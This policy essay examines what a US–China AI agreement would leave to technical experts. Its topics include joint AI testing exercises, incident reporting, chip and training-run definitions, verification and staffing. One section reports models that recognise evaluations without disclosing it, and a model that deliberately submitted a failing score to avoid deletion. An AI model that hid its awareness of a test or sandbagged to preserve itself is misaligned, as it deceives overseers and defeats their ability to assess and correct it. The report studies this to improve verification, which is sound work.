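The closest parallel in AI is a set of three joint testing exercises by an international network of government institutes. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists ten members, including the United States and the European Union. China is not a member and took no part in any of the exercises.

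In the first, reported by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on public sets of questions. On school mathematics problems, the American team measured a score of 96.4 per cent and the Singaporean team 89.9, even though both had given the model the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and output logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different methods to extract its final answer. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, while Britain's was 94.8.

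The teams could not close the second gap in the same way. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in the Singaporean team's and 73.3 in the British team's. The score combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. No team had made a mistake, but the American team had written detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the others had given it basic instructions. If an agreement had set a limit of 80, for example, the American team would have found the model over it and the other two would have found it under. Before setting such a limit, the parties would have to agree on how hard testers should try to bring out a model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation.

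The second exercise tested two other models in ten languages and also included cybersecurity tasks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Testing Exercise Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* lists a lack of standard grading rubrics among the exercise's limitations.

Grading became a bigger problem in the third exercise, which tested agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as creating a fake identity and using it to apply for a social security number. Human graders and two AI judges decided whether each agent had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Sometimes an agent started a harmful task and then stopped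 to ask a question. The humans failed it for partial compliance, but some AI judges passed it because it had not finished the task.

The human graders disagreed among themselves too, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Their problem was closer to the naval officers' trouble over "superstructure" than to the seismologists' dispute, because the graders lacked a definition. The participants recommended agreeing on how to grade doubtful cases before a test starts.

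In another part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office changed the test settings one at a time. Most changes made little difference to how often agents solved cybersecurity problems, but raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate. That model is Model E in the full report but Model F in the summary in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Under a treaty, a slip that does little harm in a research summary could start a dispute. The SCC's secretaries were comparing English and Russian texts at two in the morning to catch such discrepancies.

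The network agreed on its first shared guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators score outputs the same way whenever they compare models, but lets them vary the instructions when they want to know the best a model can do. It does not cover how to interpret results, how to test agents, or how to measure a model's tendency to behave in certain ways. So friendly governments took about twenty months to agree on the easier part of measurement. They also had some interests of their own. NIST (2026), which houses the American institute, wrote that the institute would continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

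Chinese and American experts would be unlikely to share their code and logs with each other so readily, and some test methods are secret. But they could copy the first exercise fairly easily, because Llama's weights are public and both sides could run the same model without handing over one of their own.

### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour, whereas a bomb releases the same energy whether or not there is a cable beside it to measure the explosion. In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English-language cases in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated. One agent invented a false identity as instructed, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

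AI models do not always disclose that they have recognised an evaluation. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for the previous model were 72 and 11 per cent. Testers who only read the transcripts would miss most cases in which a model recognised the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports more broadly, based on the institute's tests of models before release, that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

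A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, but it may also behave better than usual or hide what it can do. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. More realistic tasks and tools, which the participants in the third exercise recommended, should make tests harder to recognise, but testers will have to keep improving the tests as models get better at detecting them.

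Having two countries run the test does not solve this, because the seismologists' formula reduces the uncertainty only if the methods' errors are independent. In 1988, a cable in the ground and a distant seismometer had largely different weaknesses, so agreement between them was evidence that both were accurate. If a model can detect both countries' tests, those tests share a weakness, and the two teams could get identical scores while both being wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

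## What would a US–China AI agreement leave to technical experts?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed on any limits. Researchers outside government have drafted limits and ways to verify them. Both the talks and the drafts raise questions that diplomats would have to pass to engineers.

### Where the talks stand

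US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official talks on AI risk then lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed to restart them in Beijing in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina.

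The first new session took place in New York on 20 September, as part of the regular trade consultations. Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026) lists the leaders of those consultations as Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China's commerce ministry also placed the AI session under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Neither government seems to have named a separate head for the AI dialogue.

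After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but a bulletin on the same agreement from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, calls it artificial intelligence (*Urgent*, 2026). Anyone drafting a joint text in English and Chinese would first have to settle what to call the technology. Some experts thought the summit's modest steps mattered because they would allow the two powers to set up working groups (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

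On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved.

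The next day, Bessent reported an agreement between the leaders on military uses of AI. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not describe a separate round of the dialogue. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Even the military agreement would need a lot of drafting. Bessent said once that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another time that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first wording would cover a program that picks a single target, while the second might cover only the order that starts a campaign. Under either, officers and software engineers would have to define "involved", which could describe someone who studies each strike or someone who approves a list of two hundred.

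### Should the talks aim at limits?

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that specialists from government agencies should meet regularly to share what they know about assessing and reducing risks. They say the talks should not resemble arms control or involve trading concessions. Each country would adopt the safeguards it thought sensible, whatever the other did. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Red lines might come later, once the two sides trusted each other a little more.

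China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told a Brookings Institution event in October that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. Lewis said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

Several Chinese specialists are about as cautious. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow work on evaluation methods, shared terminology and communication about incidents, aisafetychina reports. Xiao's colleague Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, expects verification problems and low trust to hold back talks on nuclear and military AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept being drawn into compliance frameworks that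 the United States had defined alone. China might therefore reject even a technically sound definition if American officials had written it before Chinese experts joined the working group.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that considers superhuman AI an extinction risk, wants much stricter limits. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and move all but the smallest groups of AI chips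 into declared sites. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six fairly independent methods a government could use to check a limit on AI, though they do not prescribe the limit itself. One method relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but much of the equipment has yet to be built or tested against someone trying to defeat it. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues write that whether states will sign an agreement can depend on whether they can verify it.

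Lewis is probably right about the present, since Trump used the Shenzhen meeting to oppose global rules. But the missing data is also a reason to start the technical work early. The seismologists in Geneva began comparing methods in 1976, long before any government was ready to ban tests, and a modest exchange between AI specialists could produce some of that data. It would not produce finished definitions. A loose definition of "training run" is enough for two governments that are only sharing advice, but once there is a limit, a government that wants to exceed it gains by reading the term narrowly.

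The table lists eight questions that a short treaty text would probably leave open. The last column gives the most similar problem that the nuclear commissions and test-ban negotiators faced.

| Question | Expertise needed | Nearest nuclear problem |
|---|---|---|
| What is an incident? | Incident response, AI agents, law | The 1985 duty to report air defences switched on during a launch |
| Which evaluations count? | Model testing, biology, cybersecurity, statistics | The yield of an underground explosion |
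| What is an accelerator? | Chip design | When a missile is "heavy" |
| What is a cluster? | Networking, distributed training | When a radar works "in conjunction with" another |
| What is a training run? | Machine learning | Which part of a flight the telemetry covers |
| How do inspectors count chips? | Chip manufacturing, customs, auditing | The identifier on each missile |
| How do they inspect a data centre? | Power, cooling, hardware security | Warhead counts under a cover |
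| How does a cluster retire? | All the hardware fields | The dismantling rules of 1974 |

### Incidents and evaluations

The incident channel is the most urgent to define, because the two governments have already agreed to set it up. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

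In an interview reported in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) article *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent said he hoped for protocols on the main AI risks, including agents that escape control and non-state actors in cyberspace. He gave the example of a runaway hacking attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, and blamed OpenAI's management for it.

It is unclear when the United States should have told China about an attack like that. The duty could begin when a developer loses control of an agent, when the agent breaks into someone else's system, or only when it does damage in China. Each event requires a different kind of evidence. The developer may be the only one who knows it has lost control, the victim may discover the break-in before the developer does, and Chinese officials might learn of the damage before US officials do.

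Xiao warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. An alert is therefore most valuable in the first hours, when the sender knows least about the cause. The SCC's 1985 rule allowed thirty days to report and describe an unexpected use of air defences, which is far too slow for software that can spread in minutes. A workable rule for AI might have the sender immediately report which systems are affected and whether the owner can still stop the agent, then follow up with an explanation. No government has proposed this format.

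Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss a few worrying incidents, some of them from public information, before they negotiate detailed disclosure requirements. That seems sensible, but private companies run most of the leading AI models, so a government may not know about an incident, and a company may hesitate to report one that its own government will pass to a rival power. The SCC never had this difficulty, because the Soviet and American governments owned their missiles and radars.

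Chinese and American experts have begun to discuss terminology in unofficial talks. In November 2025, more than thirty participants from the two countries met in Dubai for the thirteenth round of a dialogue that Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) helps to run. They worked through specific scenarios, compared their terms for "loss of control" and discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

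Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, would also come up early. MacCarthy and Schonander propose beginning with three risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could bring down critical infrastructure. Each needs a different kind of test. A cybersecurity team can give a model a copy of real software and see whether it breaks in. A biology team cannot test a model by having it make a pathogen, so it has to choose safer substitute tasks and judge how well they represent the dangerous ones. Testing for rare errors requires statisticians, because even a long series of tests can miss them. If a model makes a catastrophic mistake on average once in 10,000 uses, testers who run it 10,000 times still have about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none.

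The two countries could get different scores for the same model, as friendly governments have in joint tests, so an agreement would have to specify what happens then. The best tests are also the hardest to share, because a detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon reveals some of what the builder needs to know. Sheehan suggests exchanging work on models that behave differently once they detect a test, and on sandboxes, the closed environments in which testers try to contain models. Neither country has solved these problems, so each can learn from the exchange and risks less by taking part.

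### What counts as a chip, a cluster and a training run

If an agreement limited training, its experts would first have to define "AI accelerator". The term refers to a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, but ordinary graphics chips do much the same arithmetic more slowly, so the definition needs a line between the two.

Companies can redesign products to stay under exact technical limits, as Nvidia did in response to American export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached both a set arithmetic speed and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data rate cut to 400. A year later the department dropped the data-rate test and tightened the rules on arithmetic. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does far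 less arithmetic than its H100 chip but has faster memory and is well suited to running trained models. Graybeal had warned the Senate in 1979 that exact figures would invite this kind of redesign.

Even arithmetic speed needs a careful definition. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones, so a limit on "operations" could let a company double its capacity by using shorter numbers. The export rules deal with this by multiplying the speed by the length of the number:

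989 × 16 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

where the speeds are in trillions of operations a second. This works reasonably well for one family of chips. Bessent noted that China is trying to build its own, and an index that suits Nvidia's designs might flatter or penalise Huawei's. Chip designers from both countries would have to test the measure on both countries' products, much as the seismologists needed explosions in both countries' rock.

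The definition of a cluster depends on the training limit. MIRI's draft would apply to any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (two standard servers). Scher and colleagues chose a very low figure, but the arithmetic supports it. At 40 per cent of full speed, a realistic rate for training, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would take about five years to reach the proposed ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations.

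A developer might get round a limit on cluster size by linking many small clusters. Chips that train a model together normally exchange data constantly, so inspectors could look for fast connections. But in *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of machines that communicated 500 times less than usual, with results about as good. Nobody has established how well the method works for the largest models. Networking experts would have to decide whether two buildings joined by an ordinary internet line count as one cluster, and they may have to revise their answer as training methods change.

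A training run looks simpler, because a well-known formula gives its approximate size:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested together, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure Meta reported.

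But it counts only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further, often by having it attempt millions of problems and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts takes a lot of computing but doesn't itself change the model's parameters. An agreement would have to specify whether that computing counts, and whether the total for a small model trained on a larger model's answers includes any of the larger model's total. It would also need a rule against stopping just below the limit and continuing to train the same model under another name. New START's delegations had an easier job when they defined when a telemetry recording starts and ends, because a missile's engine ignites once, at a moment everyone can recognise.

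Checking a declared run is harder than defining it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors would repeat short stretches of the run from one snapshot and check whether they reach the next. The results will not match exactly, because large groups of chips add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding. Experts would have to agree on how large a mismatch to accept, and then show that no one could hide a different run within that margin.

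### Counting chips and inspecting a data centre

Suppose a country declares its accelerators and gives inspectors a list of serial numbers. The inspectors pick some at random and ask to see them. If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing or fake, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the chips in a data centre are missing, inspectors who check 59 at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, and checking 90 raises that to 99 per cent. These numbers hardly change with the size of the data centre, so a small team could do the check in a day if it can open any server and tell a real chip from a dummy.

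Sampling from the list cannot detect chips that were never on it. To find those, auditors would have to compare each factory's output with what customers declared, accounting for exports and breakdowns. TSMC, which makes most of the leading American-designed chips, is in Taiwan, so a US–China agreement would depend on the records of a company that neither government controls. Chips made before the agreement would also be hard to trace, because nobody kept production records with a treaty in mind and some chips have changed hands through smugglers and resellers.

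Electricity use provides a partial check on the number of accelerators at a site. If each accelerator draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, then 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Satellites can see the cooling equipment and power lines of a site that large. But a hidden group of 5,000 in the same building would add only 7 megawatts, or 5 per cent, and a declared cluster's consumption can vary by more than that as its workload changes. Engineers could detect smaller discrepancies with meters on each row of servers, but the host would worry about what else the meters might reveal.

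### An illustration: retiring 100,000 accelerators

No government has proposed retiring an AI cluster, so this example is hypothetical. One side has agreed to retire a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each about as fast as an H100, and the experts apply the four tests that the SCC used for missile launchers in 1974. The owner would have three obvious ways to retire it.

| Test from 1974 | Remove the network cables and switches | Strip the building but keep the chips | Destroy the chips |
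|---|---|---|---|
| The item can no longer do its job | Not until someone rewires it | Not at that site | Yes |
| Satellites would detect an attempt to restore it | No, the work is indoors | At the old site, yes; elsewhere, probably not | No restoration to detect |
| Restoring it takes about as long as building a new one | No | No, if another hall with power is ready | Yes |
| The owner does not delay | Easy to meet | Easy to meet | About 830 chips a day to finish in four months |

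Only destruction passes all four. An owner would also resist it more than any other method, because the chips could still do permitted work, such as running medical software or weather forecasts. The Soviets objected to destroying their submarine hulls for the same reason, and the naval officers found a way for them to keep some. The equivalent for chips would be to let the owner move them to a monitored site and use them for approved work. That would require years of continued checks instead of a single act of destruction, and Baker and colleagues describe the monitoring equipment as largely unbuilt.

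Now suppose that the owner destroys the declared chips in front of inspectors, but that 5 per cent of the cluster went uncounted. That leaves 5,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent use for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), they would perform

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is sixteen times the limit in MIRI's proposed ban, which the hidden chips would pass in about six days. It is also above 10²⁵, the compute threshold at which European law presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The same chips would take about nineteen months to reach a higher limit of 10²⁶, so the accuracy inspectors need depends heavily on the limit diplomats choose.

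Missing a small share of missile silos would have mattered less than missing the same share of computing power. If American analysts had missed 5 per cent of a thousand launchers, the Soviet Union would have had fifty more missiles than it declared, and that number would have grown only if the analysts missed more launchers. The work done by a hidden computing cluster accumulates for as long as it runs, so a small cluster can eventually do as much as a large one, although the model it produces may be out of date by then.

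A six-month waiting period like that of 1974 would also be riskier in an AI agreement. An empty silo is harmless during the wait, but 5,000 hidden accelerators could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

### Why chips are harder than silos

Missiles could be moved, so the SALT negotiators limited launchers instead. An AI agreement could similarly limit large data centres, which are about as easy to spot as silos.

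The substitution worked for missiles because a large missile is of little use without a launcher, and a new silo takes many months to dig. An accelerator needs only a server, electricity, cooling and a connection. The 5,000 in the illustration would fill 625 standard servers, which a small convoy of lorries could carry and an ordinary commercial data centre could house. The chips' owner could rent the space under another company's name, or divide the chips among several buildings if distributed training methods like DiLoCo prove good enough. Inspectors would then find other companies' servers doing legitimate work beside the hidden ones.

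Chips also have many more legitimate owners than missiles do. Any missile found outside a declared base was suspicious, but universities, banks and film studios buy accelerators for their own reasons. A low limit on cluster size would subject thousands of these organisations to inspection, while a high one would make it possible to hide a group like the 5,000. Hardware experts could estimate how much hidden computing each limit would allow, but the two governments would have to decide how much to tolerate.

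## Who would sit on the AI groups?

The people who could define a training run or design a test for dangerous skills mostly work for companies and universities. The SCC was easier to staff because the American and Soviet governments could use their own officers and officials.

### Who sat on the SCC

Soon after the two countries founded the commission, US Defense Secretary Laird urged Nixon to fill the American posts quickly. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* described the commissioner's post as a State Department position and the deputy's as a Defense Department one, with staff from both. But the first two commissioners came from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a small agency separate from both departments. The first four deputies were all generals or admirals. The Soviets appointed a general, Ustinov, as commissioner and a diplomat, Karpov,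 as deputy. On both sides, the armed forces held one of the top two seats, so they helped write rules they might otherwise have opposed.

Graybeal described an unusually suitable career to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. After fourteen years at the CIA working on foreign missiles and space programmes, Graybeal moved to ACDA in 1964, helped prepare for SALT and served on its staff throughout the first round. After leaving the SCC in November 1976, Graybeal ran the CIA's Office of Strategic Research until early 1979. Analysts in Washington who sent evidence about a Soviet radar were therefore writing to a commissioner who had once done their job. Governments have been testing advanced AI models only since about 2023, so an AI commission could not find anyone with comparable experience.

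The groups that met in Geneva were small. According to the minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission, nine Americans and eight Soviets attended the full meeting on 28 May 1974, including four interpreters. A week earlier, six Americans and five Soviets had attended the working group on submarines. Only three of the eleven were naval specialists: Atkinson, Martin and Kuznetsov. On the night of 18 June, when the remaining work was mostly checking text, neither American naval officer attended.

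Some advisers did several jobs. Lieutenant Colonel DeSimone, for example, drafted the American minutes, joined the argument about shipyards and helped compare the final English and Russian pages. An AI delegation of similar size would need a few people this adaptable, as well as specialists it could bring in temporarily.

The Americans changed their leaders more often than the Soviets, who kept Ustinov and Karpov from 1973 to early 1979. In that time the Americans had two commissioners and four deputies, who came in turn from the air force, army, navy and air force again. Ustinov had been commissioner for the whole dispute over ABM-mode testing when he and Buchheim agreed on a definition in 1978. Buchheim had held his post for less than two years. The turnover did not prevent an agreement, but it left the American side more dependent on its files and junior staff.

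### The officials behind the delegation

The delegation could do little without backstopping, the work of the officials at home who write and clear its instructions. For a compliance question in the late 1970s, the State Department report printed with the 1979 hearing describes a chain with four main links:

1. Intelligence analysts compared what they saw in the Soviet Union with the text of the agreements. A steering group of the intelligence agencies oversaw this work.
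2. An interagency working group reviewed the evidence and recommended what to do.
3. If necessary, the heads of the departments and agencies took up the question.
4. The President decided whether to raise it in Geneva.

The same officials then guided what the delegation said during the discussion. Soviet complaints travelled faster. Graybeal told the senators that they went to the top of the US government by priority cable the same day.

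Most of the SCC's work was on procedures, much of which the staff in Washington could settle among themselves. In April 1974, five agencies differed only slightly on how the Soviets should scrap old missile sites. According to the National Security Council memos, the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, was "probably not even aware" of the issues. That was a good sign for the experts, because disputes are easier to settle on technical grounds when they don't reach a cabinet secretary.

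The chain was much slower when the evidence was unclear or the agencies disagreed. The Soviets first tested the SS-19 missile in April 1973, but the Americans did not raise it in the SCC until early 1975. A CIA official told the senators that analysts had needed time to work out the missile's volume precisely. Graybeal added that officials had argued about how to approach the problem.

Washington later separated daily support from policy analysis, at least for the main SALT talks. *SALT Backstopping* (Brzezinski 1977), a one-page memo from President Carter's national security adviser, called for a backstopping committee under ACDA's deputy director to handle the delegation's day-to-day needs, while an existing working group went on preparing the analytical papers. This arrangement would suit AI talks too, because an engineer in Geneva who needs permission to change one word should not have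 to wait for a policy review.

ACDA could not chair such a committee today, because the State Department absorbed it in 1999. The US–China AI dialogue grew out of trade talks led by Bessent at the Treasury. Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, predicted that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate all the agencies that would want a seat.

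### Who could come from the US side?

Diplomats and White House staff mostly ran the first official US-China AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, with support from four technical and economic agencies, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs. Asia Society argues that the main reason the channel did not survive the change of US administration was that generalists ran it. That probably gives staffing too much weight, since the new administration showed little interest in the talks for its first year. But a permanent technical staff would at least have kept the two sides in contact.

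The obvious source of evaluators is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American institute that took part in the international joint tests. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Asia Society says it has the government's largest pool of expertise in testing the most advanced AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate their models. But these agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. A CAISI expert could tell Chinese counterparts how to run a test, but could not promise that an American company would act on the result.

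The national laboratories have the most experience testing AI models in secret. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, has worked with them to assess whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The agency and the company also developed a classifier, a program that flags dangerous nuclear questions, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body. Asia Society thinks these weapons risks may be the easiest subject for early technical exchanges, because neither country wants this knowledge to spread.

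*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends bringing more laboratory scientists into unofficial US–China dialogues. Camp and Bachman single out the Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia National Laboratories, their employer and the report's publisher. The idea is still sensible, because scientists from both sides could get to know each other before their governments had anything to negotiate.

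Intelligence agencies would supply a different kind of knowledge. The National Security Agency (NSA) both attacks and defends computer networks. A June 2026 executive order put national security agencies in charge of a classified test of models' hacking ability, in coordination with CAISI. Companies can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Asia Society doubts that the NSA belongs in the first rounds of talks with China. The NSA would be most useful at home, where the CIA's analysts worked for the SCC.

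AI companies know the most about how to train and run the leading models. An agreement would need their knowledge, but a government can use it without giving them a seat. It could send written questions to a panel of company engineers and have its own staff check the answers. Congress has already created something similar, the National AI Advisory Committee, whose members come from industry, universities and civil society. That committee advises the President on AI in general, so a commission would need a smaller panel to answer narrower questions.

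None of these American bodies is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has sought the leading role, but it mainly defends networks, and AI risk also includes biological threats and loss of control. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand the models aren't the ones with power over them. The SCC never had this gap, because the officers who explained how to dismantle a submarine served in the navy that would do the work.

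### Who could come from the Chinese side?

Asia Society finds the same gap in China, although the government there has more control over companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) requires security assessments from developers of large language models, and companies need its clearance to offer generative AI services. No American agency has that power. But the CAC mainly controls online content and data, and no Chinese body both specialises in frontier risks and has authority over all the ministries concerned.

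Several Chinese ministries would want a seat. The industry ministry sets technical standards, the planning commission coordinates investment in chips and data centres, and the science ministry funds research. The public security and state security ministries cover cybercrime and intelligence, and the armed forces follow commercial AI through their own channel. The Foreign Ministry normally represents China in AI talks, but it lacks the rank to direct these bodies and relies on outside specialists, many of them at Tsinghua University. A diplomat might therefore agree to a definition in good faith and then find that the planning commission would not accept it.

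The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which American officials might assume is CAISI's counterpart, is a network of existing institutions. It was launched in February 2025 with the backing of senior figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Its members include Tsinghua's AI governance institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. The association does not test models, although some of its members do. If China named it as the official counterpart, American evaluators would still need to know which member had the tests and who could speak for the other members.

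The Shanghai AI Laboratory has one of the better claims to an evaluator's seat. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI, a group that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers, published a framework for managing frontier risks. But the laboratory also builds models, so its experts would help set tests that their colleagues' models had to pass.

The US Commerce Department put another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its export blacklist, the Entity List, in March 2025. American engineers could therefore need a licence to give its staff controlled technology, even in a working group that both presidents had approved.

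A third possibility is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in 2025 under Zeng Yi. Zeng is a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Asia Society suggests that his presence or absence would show how Beijing planned to approach the talks. It notes that American officials, including CAISI's, had not yet engaged seriously with China's safety researchers. The two countries could start that engagement well before they agreed on a commission.

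Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025, is the nearest thing the country has to an official list of frontier risks. The national cybersecurity standards committee wrote it with the country's computer emergency response centre, under the CAC's guidance. It grades risks and covers weapons misuse and loss of control. Its drafters would be good candidates for a group on terminology, since they have already had to get Chinese agencies to accept one set of terms.

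### Pay, loyalty and conflicts of interest

CAISI's main weakness as a recruiter is money. In 2025 the General Schedule, the pay scale for most American civil servants, had a maximum of $195,200 a year. Leading AI companies offer experienced researchers considerably higher salaries, and often add shares that can be worth even more. CAISI's budget has also been small for its task. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, while the companies whose models it tests spend billions.

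Closing the pay gap for a delegation would be cheap, though. Paying five specialists $300,000 each above the ceiling would cost $1.5 million a year. Congress would have to allow the exception, and the specialists' colleagues at CAISI might resent it.

Secrecy would also deter some researchers. Buchheim opened the 1979 hearing by praising the SCC's staff, who had worked hard knowing they would get no public recognition, and called the commission a "silent service". A career officer could accept that more easily than a scientist who needs publications to get the next job. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations, so its staff may already face this problem.

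A government could fill the technical seats in four main ways.

| Source | Skill | Loyalty | Conflict of interest | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent civil servants | Strong on procedure; few can test frontier models | To the government | Low, unless they are looking for a company job | Best |
| Secondees | Often the most current | Divided, if they plan to go back | High for company staff, lower for academics | Two to four years |
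| National laboratory staff | Strong on weapons, security and hardware | To the laboratory and the agency that funds it | Moderate, since the laboratory may want the work | Good |
| Part-time advisers | Can include leading researchers | Divided among several jobs | High if they hold shares | Poor |

American law already affects these choices. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, non-profit groups and federally funded laboratories for two years, which can be extended by two more. It does not cover ordinary companies, so an engineer from OpenAI or Google would normally have to resign first. Another law makes it a crime for officials to work, without a waiver, on a matter that directly affects their own finances or those of an employer with whom they are discussing a job. An expert who helped to set a compute threshold while discussing a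 job with a company that wanted it higher could be prosecuted.

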